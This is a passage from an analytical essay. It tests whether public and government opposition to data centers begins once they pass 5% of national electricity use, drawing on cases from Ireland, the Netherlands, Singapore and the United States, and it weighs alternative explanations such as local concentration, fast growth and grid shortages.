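In December 2025 CRU reopened the process. A data center must now install generation or batteries able to meet its full demand, and supply power to the grid when needed, according to Energy Connects' *Ireland Ends Moratorium on New Power Links to Data Centers*. DLA Piper adds that new renewable generation must cover at least 80% of a large site's annual demand.

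Ireland was stricter about data centers when they used 14% of its electricity than when they used 23%. It began accepting applications again once it had rules that made developers bring their own power. This suggests that the main concern was grid capacity rather than data centers' share of national electricity use.

Ireland has public opposition too. AlgorithmWatch, a group critical of the industry, argues in *What Ireland’s Data Center Crisis Means for the EU’s AI Sovereignty Plans* that the country has rebuilt its energy system around a handful of technology companies. But the official accounts of the 2021 decision describe a warning from grid engineers. By then, data centers had used more than 5% of the country's electricity for about six years.

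### The Netherlands acted below 5%

In the Netherlands, the first warning came from the industry itself. The Dutch Data Centre Association said in May 2018 that a shortage of electricity where data centers were concentrated, especially around Amsterdam, threatened the industry's expansion (DutchNews.nl's *‘Shortage of electricity is braking data centre growth in the Netherlands’* (2018)). Data centers used about 2.1% of the country's electricity that year.

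On 12 July 2019, Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped approving new data centers, when data centers used 2.4% of the Netherlands' electricity. According to the trade publication DCD, officials mainly cited a lack of space but also mentioned the load on the grid. Haarlemmermeer's planning official, Mariëtte Sedee, said that serving all the companies that wanted to come might take three or four more substations (Amsterdam Economic Board's *With a straight back to the data center policy in Haarlemmermeer*).

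The local figure was much higher than the national one. The grid operator Liander warned that data centers could use as much as 37% of Amsterdam's energy by 2030, Global Construction Review reported. Marieke van Doorninck, a city official, complained that municipalities had hardly any way to control where data centers went.

The halt lasted a year. In 2020 the two municipalities agreed to allow new data centers in designated areas if they met strict efficiency rules.

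A second dispute began over Meta's plan for a 200 MW campus in Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam. DutchNews.nl (2022) reported major controversy over the plan's expected effect on electricity supplies. In February 2022 the national government halted new hyperscale sites while it wrote rules on where they could go. The planning minister, Hugo de Jonge, said such sites took up a lot of space and used "an unreasonable amount of the available green energy". The halt did not cover Zeewolde, but the state owned part of the land and lawmakers decided not to sell it. Meta gave up the project that year.

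The Netherlands suspended new applications for hyperscale data centers until national conditions were ready, according to CMS's *Netherlands prohibits creating hyperscale data centres until national guidelines are passed*. The government later banned sites of 70 MW or more, or larger than 10 hectares, from most of the country. Data centers used 4.0% of Dutch electricity in 2022, below IDCA's threshold.

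Amsterdam went further in April 2025 and ruled out all new data centers and expansions of existing ones, according to NL Times' *Amsterdam not allowing any more data centers in the municipality* (2025). The city wanted to keep its scarce land and grid capacity for housing and other priorities. It will consider new applications only from 2035 (Computer Weekly's *Dutch datacentre growth stalls while hydrogen remains untapped*).

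Some in the industry blame politics more than shortages. Edgar van Essen, who runs a data center company in Amsterdam, told DCD that opposing data centers had become "the right thing to say at parties". But he has an obvious interest in the matter, and farmers near Microsoft's campus in Hollands Kroon, 50 km from the city, had been fighting the campus over farmland and water.

IDCA could reply that the Dutch share might have been close to 5% in 2019 under its wider definition, since its estimate of that share is about twice the official one. But Amsterdam acted because companies wanted land and power for large new buildings, not because of servers in hospitals and offices. The wider definition would also have to apply to Ireland, where adding small server rooms would push the share above 23%.

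The restrictions redirected growth more than they stopped it. The number of Dutch data centers fell slightly, from 189 in 2019 to 187 in 2023, and the industry's trade association reported that demand had moved to other parts of Europe. But Dutch data centers' electricity use rose by 85% between 2019 and 2024, mainly because large sites used more. The Dutch news site IO+ reported that in 2026 a member of parliament criticized plans for another Microsoft data center in Amsterdam, at a time when grid congestion was delaying new housing.

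### Singapore paused at 5.3%

Singapore is the best numerical match for IDCA's claim. In 2019 the government told the industry that it would temporarily stop releasing state land for data centers and pause development on state land already in use. Data centers used 5.3% of the country's electricity that year.

The trade ministry explained the decision in its *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021). Over five years, it had approved 14 data centers on industrial state land with 768 MW of computing capacity, up from 12 with 307 MW in the previous five years. The average capacity per data center more than doubled, from about 26 MW to 55 MW.

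The ministry called data centers heavy users of water and electricity and said it wanted the most resource-efficient ones. It didn't mention protests or complaints. Singapore therefore supports IDCA's claim about governments turning to regulation, but isn't evidence that public opposition begins at 5%.

Singapore later reopened to new data centers when its Economic Development Board (EDB) invited companies to compete for a limited amount of new capacity. The board favored proposals with efficient technology and wider economic benefits. In May 2024 the government announced at least 300 MW of additional capacity (MTI's *Written reply to PQ on Electricity consumption when data centres' capacities rise* (2025)). In March 2026 it told parliament that it had no predetermined upper limit on capacity and worked within its resource constraints (MDDI (2026)).

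Some of the demand went abroad. IDCA notes that strong development in nearby Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, has eased the pressure on Singapore.

### What the cases have in common

| Restriction | National share at the time | Earlier growth | Main official reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam area, July 2019 | 2.4% | Electricity use up 66% in two years | Space, load on the grid |
| Singapore, 2019 | 5.3% | Approved capacity up 150% between five-year periods | Water and electricity use |
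| Ireland, November 2021 | 14% | Electricity use up 61% in two years | Grid constraints, security of supply |
| Netherlands, hyperscale sites, February 2022 | 4.0% | Electricity use up 36% in two years | Space, use of green power |

The shares in the second column vary by a factor of almost six, but the growth rates before the Amsterdam and Irish restrictions are much closer. Fast growth may be a better warning sign than a high share, because it gives grid companies little time to build. But fast growth isn't enough by itself to bring restrictions. Irish data centers increased their electricity use by 24% in 2018, and no comparable restriction followed for three years.

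All four are government restrictions, and officials can restrict an industry few people are complaining about. Good evidence of when public opposition began is harder to find, because no pollster seems to have asked the same question in these countries over the years when their shares were rising. The clearest sign of public opposition is Zeewolde, when data centers' share of Dutch electricity was about 4%.

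Countries above 5% with little opposition would weaken the claim just as much. IDCA's figures put Luxembourg at 6.3%, Hong Kong at 6% and Australia at 5.1%, but it doesn't list any of them among the places where data centers are causing angst. Their absence from the list doesn't prove there is little opposition, but IDCA would need to explain these cases before treating 5% as a general rule. Ireland is a better documented case. Between 2015 and 2019, data centers' share of its electricity rose from 5% to 9%, before EirGrid had any policy on them.

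A threshold can also seem to exist when there isn't one. Suppose every large project has a one-in-ten chance of causing a serious dispute. A country with three projects has a 27% chance of at least one dispute, a country with 10 has a 65% chance, and a country with 30 has a 96% chance. Most countries with few projects would have no dispute and most with many would have at least one, even though the risk per project is the same everywhere.

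### The same test inside the United States

The share of electricity that data centers use varies at least as much among American states as among countries, and the states have the same federal government and much the same news. If a high share produced opposition, opposition should be strongest in the states with the highest shares.

Virginia and Oregon, which have some of the highest known shares, partly fit that prediction. S&P Global lists Northern Virginia and the banks of the Columbia River, which forms most of Oregon's border with Washington state, among the places where communities are voicing deep concerns. But Oregon's share probably passed 5% by about 2018, so concerns reported in 2026 don't show that opposition began at 5%. Neither state had a local ballot measure on data centers in 2026.

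Ohio, which had about half of November's measures, is among the four states where hyperscale sites use the most electricity. But Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in response to what its members had seen in other states.

State governments do not reliably move from incentives to regulation either. In 2025, as the national share passed 5%, West Virginia limited local governments' power to regulate data centers through zoning, according to Fortune (2026). New Hampshire's legislature defeated a similar bill in May 2026. In Texas, Hood County officials rejected a six-month moratorium after a state senator asked the attorney general to prevent it. Opposition can therefore lead a state to protect developers from local governments, the opposite of what IDCA expects.

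The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, compared Virginia and Texas, two of the largest data center markets, and concluded that differences in the design of their electricity markets had shaped their approaches to regulation.

### The US timeline

The timing of events in the US is the best evidence for IDCA's claim. By Berkeley Lab's figures, data centers' share of US electricity passed 5% around the end of 2024. S&P Global calls the second quarter of 2025 an inflection point for the risk to new projects. Project cancellations rose from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025, according to Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot*. Data centers' electricity use rose by only about 22% in 2025, so cancellations grew much faster than the industry, as one might expect if the country had crossed a threshold.

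But a lot else changed within about 18 months:

- Electricity bills: PJM's much higher capacity prices took effect in June 2025, in the same quarter as S&P Global's inflection point.
- Awareness: many more adults had heard a lot about data centers by August 2026 than in January.
- Project size: CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* links the moratoriums partly to larger proposals, which take officials longer to review.
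- The election: candidates in the November 2026 midterms had a reason to take up an issue that voters in both parties cared about.

The growth of data centers was also unusually visible, since they accounted for half of the new electricity demand in the United States in 2025 (Bove, 2026, *Half of all new electricity demand in the U.S. last year*). People who read this may worry about the industry whether its share of total demand is 4% or 6%.

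The US passing 5% isn't enough to separate these causes. If its share had passed 5% in 2019, when electricity prices were steadier and few people had heard of AI data centers, the public might not have noticed. Data Center Watch was also already tracking disputes in 2023, before the share reached that level. Its lead analyst, Miquel Vila, told S&P Global that opposition would probably keep growing along with the industry, which implies a gradual relationship rather than one that begins at a particular level.

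### Other explanations for when opposition starts

Local concentration explains several cases that the national share doesn't. Amsterdam acted when data centers used 2.4% of Dutch electricity because its own grid and land were under pressure, and the metropolitan area has 71% of the Dutch market. Ireland's data centers are mostly around Dublin. The national share also depends on the size of the country. Average demand on the Irish grid is about 4 GW, according to Uptime Institute's *Ireland* (2026), so a single site drawing 200 MW would use 5% of the country's electricity. The same site would use 0.04% in the United States, but its neighbors would face just as much noise and traffic.

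Grid shortages explain the government restrictions best. Officials in Ireland and Amsterdam cited the grid, and Ireland relaxed its rules for companies that bring their own power. IDCA partly accepts this explanation. It expects France, Slovakia and Slovenia to take some of Europe's demand because nuclear power gives them very strong grids. If a strong grid lets a country host more data centers without trouble, the limit should vary by country. Shortages explain less about residents' objections to noise, lost farmland or secrecy.

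Secrecy probably matters most in individual disputes, such as the one in Lewiston, Maine. But developers have negotiated in private for years, so secrecy alone can't explain why opposition rose sharply in 2025 and 2026. More likely, it rose because many more communities received data center proposals and already knew what to object to.

The dispute may also be an ordinary conflict over where to put something large and unpopular. Professor Aldrich of Northeastern University argues that data centers are following the usual course of such conflicts, in which developers who meet organized resistance move elsewhere. On this view, opposition spreads partly because rejected developers take their plans to new towns, where residents may organize in turn. Dutch and Singaporean restrictions similarly sent demand across borders.

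These explanations overlap, and several can be true at once. A campus that doubles a small utility's load in two years is concentrated, fast-growing and likely to strain the grid. Researchers could separate them only with data that most countries don't yet collect:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| National threshold | Opposition jumps as each country passes 5%, whatever its local conditions | Metered national shares and the same poll question every year |
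| Local concentration | The share in a city or utility area predicts opposition better than the national share | Metered use by utility area |
| Speed of growth | Opposition follows rapid growth, even from a low share | Quarterly electricity use and the size of new proposals |
| Grid shortage | Restrictions come where spare capacity runs out | Waiting times and spare capacity at substations |
| Secrecy | Late disclosure leads to more rejections of otherwise similar projects | Dates of first talks, publication and final decision |

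Ireland already publishes data centers' electricity consumption every quarter, and EIA's proposed survey could eventually provide similar data for the larger American sites. Comparing only countries would be a weak test because just about a dozen are at or above 5%, according to IDCA's figures. Comparing the hundreds of utility areas in the United States would be far more informative, particularly if researchers could follow each one before and after data centers' share of its electricity passed 5%.

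Germany and the UK could provide a test of the 5% claim. If Ember's 4% figure is right, data centers' share of electricity could pass 5% in both countries within a few years. IDCA, or anyone who doubts its claim, could decide now how to measure opposition there, then see whether opposition jumps at 5% or keeps growing as before.
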